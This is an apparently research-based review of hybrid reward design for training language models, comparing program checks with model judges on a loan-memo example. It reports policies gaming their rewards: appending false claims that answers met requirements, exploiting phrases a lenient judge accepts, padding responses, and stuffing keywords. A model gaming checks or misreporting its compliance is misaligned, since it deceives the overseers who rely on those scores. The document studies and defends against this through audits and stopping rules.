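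In *SearchArt* (2026), which trains models to search for information, the program either accepts an answer or returns "inconclusive", and a judge decides the inconclusive cases. The formula includes no outright rejection, so even a clearly different number could go to the judge. For the loan memo, it would be better if the program accepted 1,800, rejected 1,910 and returned "inconclusive" for "EUR 1.800" if it can't determine whether the point marks decimals or thousands.

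Tian and colleagues' gate for forbidden mistakes gives the judge the final say, which is reasonable when the judge assesses something the answer check does not cover. But their judge doesn't see the image the question is about, so its veto is only as reliable as the written description of the mistake.

The next table applies these rules to the loan memo.

| Program | Judge | Likely cause | Action |
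|---|---|---|---|
| Within the word limit | Over the limit | The judge estimated the length | Keep the program's verdict and remove the criterion from the judge |
| Within the word limit | Rambling | The graders assessed different qualities | Keep both verdicts and reword the judge's criterion |
| Can't read the interest | Correct | Unfamiliar notation | Ask the judge only about the notation, then improve the parser |
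| Reads 1,910 | Correct | The judge is lenient | Keep the program's verdict |
| Reads the same other figure in most memos | Correct | The stored target may be wrong | Remove the check for this prompt and ask a person |
| Correct interest | Wrong interest | The memo gives two figures, or the extractor chose the wrong one | Ask a person |

### When to ask a person

People can't settle every conflict during training. Weng and colleagues score 512 responses per step for about 800 steps, or roughly 410,000 responses. If the graders seriously disagreed on 1% of them, people would have to read about 4,100. It makes more sense for people to examine a sample of each kind of disagreement and decide which grader needs to change.

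Disagreements are most urgent when they are becoming more common, involve a mandatory criterion, or often change the sign of an advantage. A sample of about 50 cases is enough to reveal a badly broken grader. If the judge is right in only five of them, its true success rate in such disagreements is probably below 20%. Reviewers should see the prompt, the response and the requirement, but not the two verdicts. They should also read some responses on which the graders agree, because both graders may have made the same mistake.

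Until the reviewers have decided, the developer can leave the disputed criterion out of the score for every response to the prompt. If the criterion is mandatory, pausing training on the affected prompts is safer. Correcting the grader later doesn't undo what the policy has learned, so the developer should also log when the disagreement began and which saved version of the policy came before it.

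## Testing for credit that responses do not deserve

To find undeserved credit, the developer has to test the graders on responses with known faults before training, and on the policy's own responses during training. A log of disagreements between the program and the judge isn't enough, because it can't reveal a response that both wrongly accept. It also can't reveal errors on criteria that only one grader scores, which are nearly all the criteria in a well-sorted rubric.

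### Why training magnifies rare mistakes

In an evaluation, a grader that wrongly accepts one response in 200 raises a model's average score by at most half a percentage point. Yu and colleagues point out that grading errors only add noise when the set of responses is fixed, but in training a systematic error gives the model an incentive to produce responses that exploit it.

Suppose a loan prompt is so difficult that the policy never finds the right interest, but one memo in 200 contains a vague phrase that the grader accepts as an answer. About 4% of groups of eight will include such a memo. In those groups, the accepted memo typically gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. In the other 96%, all eight memos fail the criterion, which gives the policy no signal about interest, so everything it learns about interest comes from the grader's mistake. Once one memo in 20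 uses the phrase, a third of the groups contain it and the policy learns to use it faster.

If the grader accepts the phrase in just 18% of memos and the policy calculates the right figure in only 10%, using the phrase gets more reward on average than a real attempt. False positives are therefore most dangerous on difficult prompts, where real attempts rarely succeed.

### Auditing the graders before training

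The four types of faulty response whose error rates appeared earlier come from an audit by Yu and colleagues, who tested their grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 250 of each faulty type. The adversarial responses sound expert or complete but don't give the correct answer, and they follow patterns that had fooled a grader in an earlier search.

For the other three types, a language model rewrote ordinary responses and recorded how much credit each response deserved on each criterion, since a faulty response can still meet some criteria. Two other models checked the labels for all four types, and a program removed responses that included the target answer by accident.

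The table gives percentages. In the full system, the extractor sees neither the target nor the image.

| Version of the grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False positives: no final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Without program checks | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Target visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
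| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary responses hardly differs between the versions, so a developer who looked only at that column would drop the program checks. The differences appear only on faulty responses. Most are a few points, and with 250 responses per category, the 18.0% could easily be off by four or five points. But every version graded the same responses, and the full system had the lowest false positive rate in all four categories, which is more convincing than any single gap.

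The program checks did worse than the judge on adversarial responses, but replacing them with the judge does not seem to help. The version without programs had an overall rate of 21.2%, so if the rate on the criteria the judge already scored stayed at 13.7%, the rate on the criteria that programs had checked must have risen to about 27%. Those criteria seem to be easier to exploit whichever grader scores them.

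A developer can build a similar set for the loan memo by taking correct memos and removing the interest figure, changing it to 1,910 euros, or replacing the whole memo with a fluent text about credit scores. The judged criteria need faulty examples too, such as a memo that repeatedly calls its reasoning simple but never explains it. Such a set covers only the faults that somebody thought of, and the policy may produce others.

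### Responses that claim to comply

Liu and Wang show what can happen when a policy finds a weakness in its reward during training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each of four rewards. Two came from versions of their own system, whose judge can run programs, and two from earlier reward models, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, whose judges cannot. Arena-Hard measures the general quality of a model's answers, and its style-controlled score corrects for features such as length and formatting. The strict IFEval score is the percentage of prompts for which the response meets every requirement exactly as written.

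| Reward during training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style controlled | Strict IFEval | IFEval answers that claim compliance (of 541) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.9 | 53.1 | 72.1 | 1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 62.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 | 56 |
| Rubric-RM | 56.0 | 54.0 | 75.0 | 1 |
| Liu and Wang, first version | 52.5 | 52.5 | 76.0 | 2 |
| Liu and Wang, rubric writer trained further | 56.0 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 2 |

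The policy trained with Rubric-ARM gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, but only 2.5 after correction for style, and it lost 8.7 points on strict IFEval. It ended 133 of its 541 IFEval answers with a summary or self-assessment, compared with 10 for the base model. Of those 133 endings, 56 included an explicit claim that the answer met the requirements.

The sentences that the policy added about how well it had followed the instructions often broke the requirements. The policy scored 75.4 on IFEval's loose score, which also accepts a response that passes once its first line, last line or bold markup is removed. On another test, it failed 63% of the capitalization requirements, compared with 4% for the base model. For example, an answer that must be entirely in lowercase fails if the policy adds a normally capitalized sentence.

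The lack of tools does not by itself explain the whole difference. Rubric-RM's judge has no tools either, yet the policy trained with it claimed compliance once and improved on IFEval. The two earlier judges compare responses in pairs, while Liu and Wang's scores each response separately. The earlier models also learned to write rubrics from contrasts between good and bad responses, and they are twice the size. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so chance may also have contributed.

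A further experiment suggests that repeated feedback mattered. Liu and Wang used the same judge, Rubric-ARM, to pick the best and worst of several responses, then trained the policy on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimization. The judge never scored the new responses that the policy wrote during training, and the strict IFEval score rose to 73.9 instead of falling to 63.4.

A program can easily search every training response for claims of compliance. The developer can then delete the claims from 100 responses and have the judge score both versions of each. If the scores fall when nothing else has changed, the judge is rewarding the claims.

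### When a judge's errors grow during training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked undeserved credit through whole training runs. For medical prompts and again for scientific prompts, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same. Model judges scored every criterion, so the results apply to the judged part of a hybrid reward.

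A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the responses but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy's responses to 300 fixed test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They then calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

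The error rates in the next table come from the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts per field and use the panel's majority vote. All figures are percentages.

| Training judge | Field | Criteria wrongly accepted | Criteria wrongly rejected | New credit the panel rejects, during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | medicine | 10.3 | 6.8 | rises from 39 to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | science | 19.8 | 4.4 | rises from 63 to 75 |
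| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 4.8 | 3.2 | 15 to 21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 5.5 | 2.4 | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak medical judge wrongly accepted only about one criterion in ten, but by the end of training, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

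The error rates in the table are shares of all verdicts. The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the medical criteria, so 10.3% of all verdicts corresponds to roughly 14% of the unmet criteria. The 14% figure is the one comparable to the false positive rates used earlier to correct judge scores.

The starting level of 39% probably includes some chance variation. If a judge's verdict on a criterion varies by chance, an accidental acceptance counts as new credit even though the policy hasn't learned anything. The increase from that level is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the level itself. The panel can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit the panel rejected in that model's runs may have been deserved.

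HealthBench, an outside test that grades medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians, supports the main result. The policy trained with the weak medical judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so someone watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

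Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model classify 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36%, the response met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but less precise point. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these mistakes. An audit of the loan judge should therefore include memos that recommend a loan without giving the required reason, memos that only hint at a risk, and memos that mention fees in general when the rubric asks about late fees.

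### A stop signal from the policy itself

Regrading responses with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view. The developer then calculates how probable the policy finds these responses with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

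Both averages are per token. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without seeing the rubric as it would with the rubric in view.

In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judges, the gap stalled or reversed partway through training, which would have been a reasonable point to stop. But the evidence comes from one training run per setting, and the gap doesn't identify which criteria are receiving undeserved credit. It is also based on the rubric as the goal, so it is unlikely to reveal that the rubric leaves out something important.

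### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Criteria missing from the rubrics caused problems even with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy with the original model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The next table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

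| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. The policy could raise its score by adding material, and its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the weight concerns errors and unwanted content, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. That fits the explanation, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by training on rubrics with a different balance.

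The instructions for the comparison without rubrics may exaggerate the decline. Judges must rate conciseness and rank a short, accurate response above a longer one with several errors. Without those instructions, they might have rated the long responses higher. The instructions are less likely to explain the fall in factual correctness.

A hybrid reward can prevent some of this growth because a program can enforce a word limit. The loan memo would fail its 200-word check if it tripled in length, but extra facts could still replace a useful explanation within the limit. The rubric therefore also needs criteria for what a memo should avoid, such as unsupported claims about fees.

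### Passing the checks with a worse answer

Training on program checks alone can also reward bad answers, as the tiramisu recipes showed. In a more extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices and requires certain keywords, at least 972 words and several highlighted sections. The model repeats the keywords in bold instead of working out the price.

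*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in five settings, using models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on constraints raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. The paper also compared three pairs of released OLMo 3 models. In each pair, the version trained with reinforcement learning followed more constraints but gave worse answers.

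Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because a strict constraint can rule out the best answer. To separate this loss from reward hacking, Yoon and colleagues looked at prompts on which the model met the constraints both before and after training. Its ratings on these prompts still fell by an average of 1.26 points, although it had already shown that it could meet the constraints with a better answer. On prompts where it met the constraints only after training, its ratings fell by 2.05 points.

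The original model's probabilities can again serve as a warning sign. Yoon and colleagues calculated the probability of each response under the original model, given the request without the constraints. For the smallest model, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91 during training, while responses shrank from 485 to 152 tokens.

The policy also exploited this probability when it was added directly to the reward. The log-probability rose to −0.68, but the responses became long and repetitive, and their average rating was 1.91, even lower than after training on constraints alone. A fixed bonus for staying within a range based on the original model's answers worked much better. Across the five settings, it kept the average rating at 4.59 and still raised the IFBench score to 34.6. A measure that is useful for detecting problems can become less useful once the policy is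 rewarded for it, so developers should keep some tests out of the reward.

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried adding a preference model's score for responses that met at least one constraint. This brought AlpacaEval back up from 21.3 to 31.6, but IFBench reached only 30, compared with 44.6 for training on constraints alone. General quality can therefore recover while instruction following gets much worse, so an acceptance test has to measure both.

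### What to measure and when to stop

The next table is an acceptance list based on these results. The sample sizes mostly follow the studies above. The limits are suggestions that a developer should adjust to the task, because none of the studies tested them as stopping rules.

| When | What to measure | Sample | Do not start, or stop, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | False positives on each mandatory criterion | 200 responses that people agree fail it | the rate is above 5% |
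| Before training | Undeserved credit for faulty responses | 250 in each of the four categories | a category earns credit more often than the policy does by answering difficult prompts correctly |
| Every 25 steps | New credit that a stronger panel rejects | 300 fixed prompts | the share is 10 points above its first value at two checkpoints in a row |
| Every 25 steps | The panel's score and the training reward | the same 300 prompts | the reward keeps rising but the panel's score has not improved for 100 steps |
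| Every 100 steps | Preference between the policy and the original model, without the rubric | 300 prompts, in both orders | the original model wins more than 56% |
| Every 100 steps | Quality of responses that pass every check | 300 prompts that the original model also passed | the average falls by more than 0.5 out of 10 |
| Every 100 steps | Strict checks that are not part of the reward | about 500 prompts | the score is five points below the original model's |
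| Every step | Response length and claims of compliance | all training responses | length doubles, or claims appear in more than 1% of responses |

Small samples can miss rare mistakes. If none of 300 faulty responses receives credit, the true rate is probably below 1%, but if none of 30 does, it could still be nearly 10%. The 56% limit also allows for chance, since one of two equally good models would rarely beat the other on more than 56% of 300 prompts. This limit would have stopped all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs before the end, including those with the strong judge.

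The 10-point limit on rejected credit also comes from their results. The share of rejected credit stayed within about five points of its initial value with the strong judge, but rose by 12 points in science and 26 in medicine with the weak judge. If one call grades a whole rubric, a panel of three needs 900 calls per checkpoint. A developer who can't afford that could run the panel every 100 steps and use the gap in the policy's own probabilities between those runs.

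The counts in the last row are only a reason to pause and read about 50 of the affected responses, since longer memos may be better. People should also read a sample of newly credited responses at each panel check, because a panel of models can make the same mistakes as the training judge.

After stopping training, the developer should return to a version of the policy saved before the measure began to worsen. The developer should also add the responses that earned undeserved credit to the audit set. The repaired grader has to pass the whole audit again before training resumes, because a fix for one kind of response can make the grader more lenient towards another.

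## What the hybrid reward gains and what it costs

A hybrid reward takes more work to build than a reward with one grader. Developers could use only the judge if they trust it, or only program checks if their tasks have known answers. Using both makes sense only if the policy improves enough to justify the extra work. Several experiments measure that improvement, but few of them change only the grader.

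### Removing one grader at a time

Peng and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Tulu 3 model with four versions of their reward. The table gives its scores, in percent, on the benchmarks from their comparison of judges.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code on hard constraints, soft ones ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
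| Judge on soft constraints, hard ones ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Judge on all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Hybrid | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |

The hybrid reward beats the code-only version by a large margin, but the code-only version gave no reward for the 77.7% of training constraints that were soft. On CFBench, training with the code-only reward produced a worse policy than no reinforcement learning.

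When the judge-only reward ignored hard constraints, the IFEval score was 8.3 points below the hybrid's. Letting the judge grade those constraints recovered 5.5 points, and grading them with code instead recovered the other 2.8. So most of the benefit came from rewarding hard constraints at all, and about a third came from grading them with a program.

Those 2.8 points are about 15 of IFEval's 541 prompts, and Peng and colleagues report one score per version with no measure of spread. The hybrid also led by 2.8 points on Multi-IF and 2.0 on CFBench, so chance is a less likely explanation. The soft-only version's 1-point advantage on CFBench is too small to mean much.

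Part of the hybrid's lead may come from partial credit. A response that passes only one of the hybrid's two graders gets half the reward, but it would get nothing from a judge that gave a single verdict on all constraints. A cleaner test would have the judge give separate verdicts on hard and soft constraints and average them.

With the hybrid reward, one policy's AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and that of a second policy, which started from a reasoning model, fell only slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. Pyatkin and colleagues, by contrast, saw a loss of general quality after training on program checks alone. The two studies used different starting models and data, so the contrast is at most weak evidence that the hybrid reward prevents this loss.

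### Adding code to a judge

Weng and colleagues kept the policy, prompts and training budget fixed and changed only the reward. The policy averaged 47.8 on three benchmarks when trained on the judge's rubric score and overall score. Adding the code score to the reward raised the average to 49.9.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
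| Preference-based reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

Adding program checks raised scores by 3.5 points on IFEval, 2.0 on IFBench and 0.9 on WritingBench. Repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by up to about half a point, so the gain on writing is uncertain. The policy trained with the preference-based reward model wrote about as well as the one trained with the rubric, but it followed instructions slightly worse on IFEval than before training.

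In this comparison, adding code also gives explicit constraints a larger share of the reward, so some of the improvement may come from that extra weight rather than from the program's accuracy. Giving a judge the same constraints at the same weight would separate the two effects.

Weng and colleagues also used their reward to pick the best of several finished responses on RewardBench v2. They tested it with two judges, the weaker of which was Qwen3-30B-A3B.

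| Judge | Scores from the judge | Precise instructions, without and with code | Overall, without and with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | overall score | 34.4 → 46.6 | 66.3 → 68.3 |
| | rubric | 41.7 → 51.8 | 72.2 → 73.8 |
| | both | 44.2 → 53.8 | 76.5 → 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | overall score | 61.8 → 66.4 | 80.0 → 80.7 |
| | rubric | 54.4 → 59.6 | 77.0 → 77.8 |
| | both | 68.3 → 71.0 | 84.7 → 85.1 |

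Nearly all of the improvement in the overall score comes from precise instructions, one of its six categories. The scores for mathematics, safety and ties didn't change. Factual accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. A likely reason is that a response with a factual error sometimes passes more surface checks than a correct one.

Adding code raised accuracy on precise instructions by roughly 10 to 12 points with the weaker judge and 3 to 5 with the stronger one. Switching to the stronger judge helped more than adding code. The stronger judge scored 68.3 without programs, while the weaker one scored 53.8 with them. Judges have kept improving, so a pipeline built today would probably gain less accuracy from code than these figures suggest. A separate argument for code is that it makes the reward harder to exploit. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, removing the programs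 left accuracy on ordinary responses unchanged but increased undeserved credit on faulty ones.

### Adding a judge to program checks

Yu and colleagues made the opposite comparison. Their baseline used a program to check the final answer to each visual question, and their hybrid used the full rubric. The table gives the average score on 15 benchmarks, on which the untrained model averaged 73.5.

| Training data | Program only | Hybrid | Difference |
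|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

Program checks alone produced 63% to 83% of the hybrid's improvement over the untrained model. The hybrid scored higher in 31 of the 45 comparisons, lower in 12 and the same in two. Some differences were large. After training on DeepVision, for example, the hybrid led by 5.7 points on MathVerse and trailed by 3.6 on DynaMath, both mathematics benchmarks.

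The hybrid also introduced the rubrics, the rescaling within groups, the gate on essential criteria and the trained grader, so the judge can't be credited with the whole difference. Yu and colleagues also saved ten versions of each policy during training and reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. Choosing the best of ten inflates the scores in both columns. It may also hide an advantage of the hybrid, because the program-only policies more often peaked early and then declined, and their reported scores leave out that decline.

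In their results, Yu and colleagues report a larger improvement on OpenMMR than on the other two datasets. In their discussion, however, they describe it as the smallest of the three and suggest that OpenMMR's visual puzzles make good rubrics hard to write.

### Comparisons between whole systems

Liu and Wang compared policies trained with their tool-using judge to policies trained with two earlier rubric judges that read responses without using tools. Reinforcement learning with the two versions of their system raised the average score over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 56.6 and 57.4. The policies trained with the earlier judges averaged 55.1 and 51.8, and the one that scored 51.8 was the policy that learned to claim compliance.

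The advantage was clearest on explicit constraints. On MulDimIF, which tests instructions with several constraints, the base policy scored 51.7. The policies trained with Liu and Wang's rewards scored 58.7 and 55.6, and those trained with other rewards scored 51.3 and 39.3. On Arena-Hard, Liu and Wang's rewards did not consistently do better. When the reward was used to select fixed training pairs instead, their system scored highest on every measure, though by small margins on Arena-Hard.

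These systems differ in more than whether they run code, and there is evidence that an interpreter alone is not enough. With access to Python but before training, Liu and Wang's small model picked the better response in 70.7% of pairs based on IFEval, about the same as the best earlier rubric judge without tools (70.8%). This rose to 81.4% after training.

Liu and Wang also had each judge choose the best of 16 responses to an instruction. On IFEval, the responses chosen by their judge, which writes its own checks, scored 85.1, compared with 81.4 for the strongest rival judge and 75.3 for a single response. Choosing with the benchmark's own programs would have given 89.9, so their judge achieved about two-thirds of the improvement possible with exact checks. The remaining third is a reason for developers to write exact checks in advance where they can.

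Jia and colleagues replaced a preference-based reward model with their rubric system, which combines pairwise judgements with program checks. The policy's average score over five benchmarks rose from 68.4 to 71.3. Most of the increase came from a 10.6-point gain on JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. On instruction following, the policy gained only 0.7 points on IFEval but 4.2 on IFScale, a harder test. The experiment compares the whole rubric system with a reward model, so it doesn't show how much the program checks contributed.

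Weng and colleagues offer another loose comparison, in which the training data and settings differed as well as the reward. Rubicon-Preview, a released model trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B on rubric scores, gained 8.6 points on Arena-Hard v2 but lost 2.7 on IFEval and 2.2 on IFBench. Training the same starting model with the hybrid reward improved all three scores, by 7.9, 2.1 and 3.4 points respectively.

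### How far the pattern holds

Across these experiments, program checks help with explicit constraints and do little elsewhere. IFEval shows the effect most clearly but may exaggerate it, because it also uses programs to score responses. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that training with exact checks on IFEval's 25 types of constraint uses the same family of rules as the test. A policy could then raise its score by satisfying the checkers' particular reading of a constraint. IFBench tests unfamiliar constraints, so the 2.0 points that Weng and colleagues gained there are better evidence of a general skill.

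Program checks can also do harm when nothing else in the reward protects answer quality. Yoon and colleagues tested five models on nine broader measures of instruction following. Training on program checks alone improved on the original model in only 14 of the 45 comparisons. Adding the bonus for responses that the original model rates as plausible raised this to 40. Program checks alone beat the combined reward in four of the 45 direct comparisons, all on format, the measure closest to the training constraints.

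Constraints on individual words were the hardest for the original models, and they produced both the largest gains in compliance and the largest losses in quality. For the loan memo, this would suggest more caution with a check that bans many words than with one that requires a table.

There is also evidence that training can succeed without program checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that replaced them with narrow criteria written by experts. Models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters then improved on agent benchmarks they had not trained on. This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' result, in which a judge grading everything produced 83% of the hybrid's gain on IFEval. The surveyed work doesn't show that a hybrid would have done worse.

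When Yoon and colleagues used the original policy as a weak judge of its own later responses, the trained policy satisfied 28.1% of the constraints on IFBench, and its answers averaged 4.64 out of 10 for quality. The original models averaged 27.0% and 4.51 across the five settings. These figures don't cover exactly the same models, but they suggest that self-judging preserved quality and barely improved constraint following.

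*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. If that were true of all errors, replacing a fairly good judge with code would hardly matter. Hou's experiments with randomly reversed verdicts support the claim for random errors. The training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which a weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit, are reason for caution about systematic ones. A developer can use a cheaper judge if its errors look random, but should first test whether particular kinds of response reliably fool it.

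### What the judge costs

Program checks take very little computing time, so almost all of a hybrid's running cost comes from the judge. Three groups report the judge's cost.

| | Peng and colleagues | Weng and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | QwQ-32B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| GPUs for judging | 8 | 16 | 128 |
| Scoring time per training step | 180 s | 247 s | 1,280 s |
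| Share of the step | 80% | 44% | 45% |

Weng and colleagues, like Peng and colleagues, scored 512 responses per step. Their figures in the table are for a run in which scoring began only after the policy had generated all its responses. A step then took 563 seconds, against 313 seconds with program checks alone. When the judge scored finished responses while the policy was still generating others, a step took 449 seconds. With the faster but weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, it took 337 seconds, 7.7% longer than with program checks alone.

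These times understate the compute used, because the judge ran on 16 GPUs of its own, as many as the policy used for training. Counting both sets, a step with the stronger judge used 32 × 449 = 14,368 GPU-seconds, compared with 16 × 313 = 5,008 for program checks alone. Training took 43.5% longer but used almost three times as much GPU time. Even with the faster judge, GPU time more than doubled. The true figures may be somewhat lower, since other training runs shared the judging service.

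Jia and colleagues' run lasted about 123 hours. If its 128 judging GPUs were reserved throughout, judging alone took nearly 16,000 GPU-hours. Weng and colleagues used 672 to 1,728 GPU-hours to train each of their policies, not counting the judge.

Writing the rubrics can take a lot of compute too. Weng and colleagues had an open model with 397 billion parameters write rubrics for 1,865 prompts, which occupied 16 GPUs for about six hours. At that rate, rubrics for their roughly 13,000 training prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, as many as they used to train the policy that needed the least compute. GPT-5 wrote rubrics for the same prompts through its paid interface in ten minutes. Either way, the developer only has to generate the rubrics once and can reuse them in later runs.

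The open model's rubrics were slightly worse. With the rubric as the only score, accuracy on RewardBench v2 fell from 77.0 to 75.0. With the full hybrid, it fell only from 85.1 to 84.5, so the other components made up for some of the weaker rubrics' faults.

A hybrid reward costs more to run than program checks alone, because it adds a judge and possibly a second set of GPUs. It should cost about the same as a judge that grades everything, or a little less, because the judge has fewer criteria to read. The saving is smaller in a system such as Yu and colleagues', where a model still has to extract the values that the programs check.

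### Making the judge cheaper

The obvious first step is to run the judge while the policy generates responses, because this doesn't change the reward. Weng and colleagues cut the extra time per step from 79.9% to 43.5% this way. The number of judgements stays the same, so this saves time but little computation.

A smaller judge needs fewer GPUs and less time. Peng and colleagues' distilled 7-billion-parameter judge used one GPU instead of eight and took 120 seconds per batch instead of 180, which is one-twelfth of the GPU time. If the rest of the step took as long as before, the whole step became about 27% shorter. However, the policy scored 4.5 points lower on IFEval.

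A judge can also be larger than the task requires. When Li and colleagues trained models on medical tasks, a judge with 7 billion parameters led to a HealthBench score of 60.3, one with 120 billion to 66.2, and one with 235 billion to 66.4. A short training run with each candidate judge would show the size beyond which a larger judge adds little for a particular task.

The judge can reason more about some criteria than others. Weng and colleagues let the judge answer without a chain of reasoning on criteria with a weight of 1 or 2, and saw no noticeable loss in preliminary trials. For the loan memo, the judge could give a quick verdict on a minor point of style and reason at length about whether a borrower would understand the recommendation.

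A gate saves judge calls if it runs before the judge, as in the OpenEnv example, but it saves few once most responses pass. Scoring a random sample of the criteria, as in JC-RL, would keep reducing the judge's work throughout training. The plausibility bonus that Yoon and colleagues tested needs only the original model's probabilities, so the judge doesn't have to write anything. The bonus protects the general quality of a response but can't enforce a criterion such as "explains why this loan is the cheapest".

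*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) removes the judge from the training loop. The policy generates a response from the prompt alone. A copy of the original model, with the rubric added to its context, then processes the response and calculates which tokens it would have been likely to produce at each position. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the copy's. Each token gets its own target, so the method also avoids reducing several criteria to one number.

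The copy with the rubric can teach only what it can do itself. If it can't count accurately to 200 words, it can't reliably teach the policy to meet a 200-word limit, even when the rubric states that limit. A developer could use this method for clarity and tone and check the word limit with a program, though that combination would need testing.

### What companies report using

Weng and colleagues cite the technical reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as signs that rubrics, generative graders and programs matter in large-scale training. Because they cite the reports together, the citation doesn't show that each company uses all of these signals, or that any of them assigns individual criteria to different graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi when it discusses rewarding style, consistency and length as well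 as correctness.

Jia and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, trained an in-house model with 235 billion parameters. Their reward adds a fixed amount to the judge's score for each constraint the response meets and subtracts the same amount for each one it breaks. They don't divide the total adjustment by the number of constraints, so the program checks have more influence on the reward when a prompt has many constraints.

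Yu and colleagues at Huawei and Li and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto also split the criteria between programs and a model. Huawei's system withholds the reward when a response fails an essential criterion, while Li Auto's sets the reward to the weighted share of criteria met. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model improved from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench through the combined effect of fine-tuning, new rubrics and reinforcement learning. These papers describe research experiments, so they are only indirect evidence of how the companies train the models they sell.
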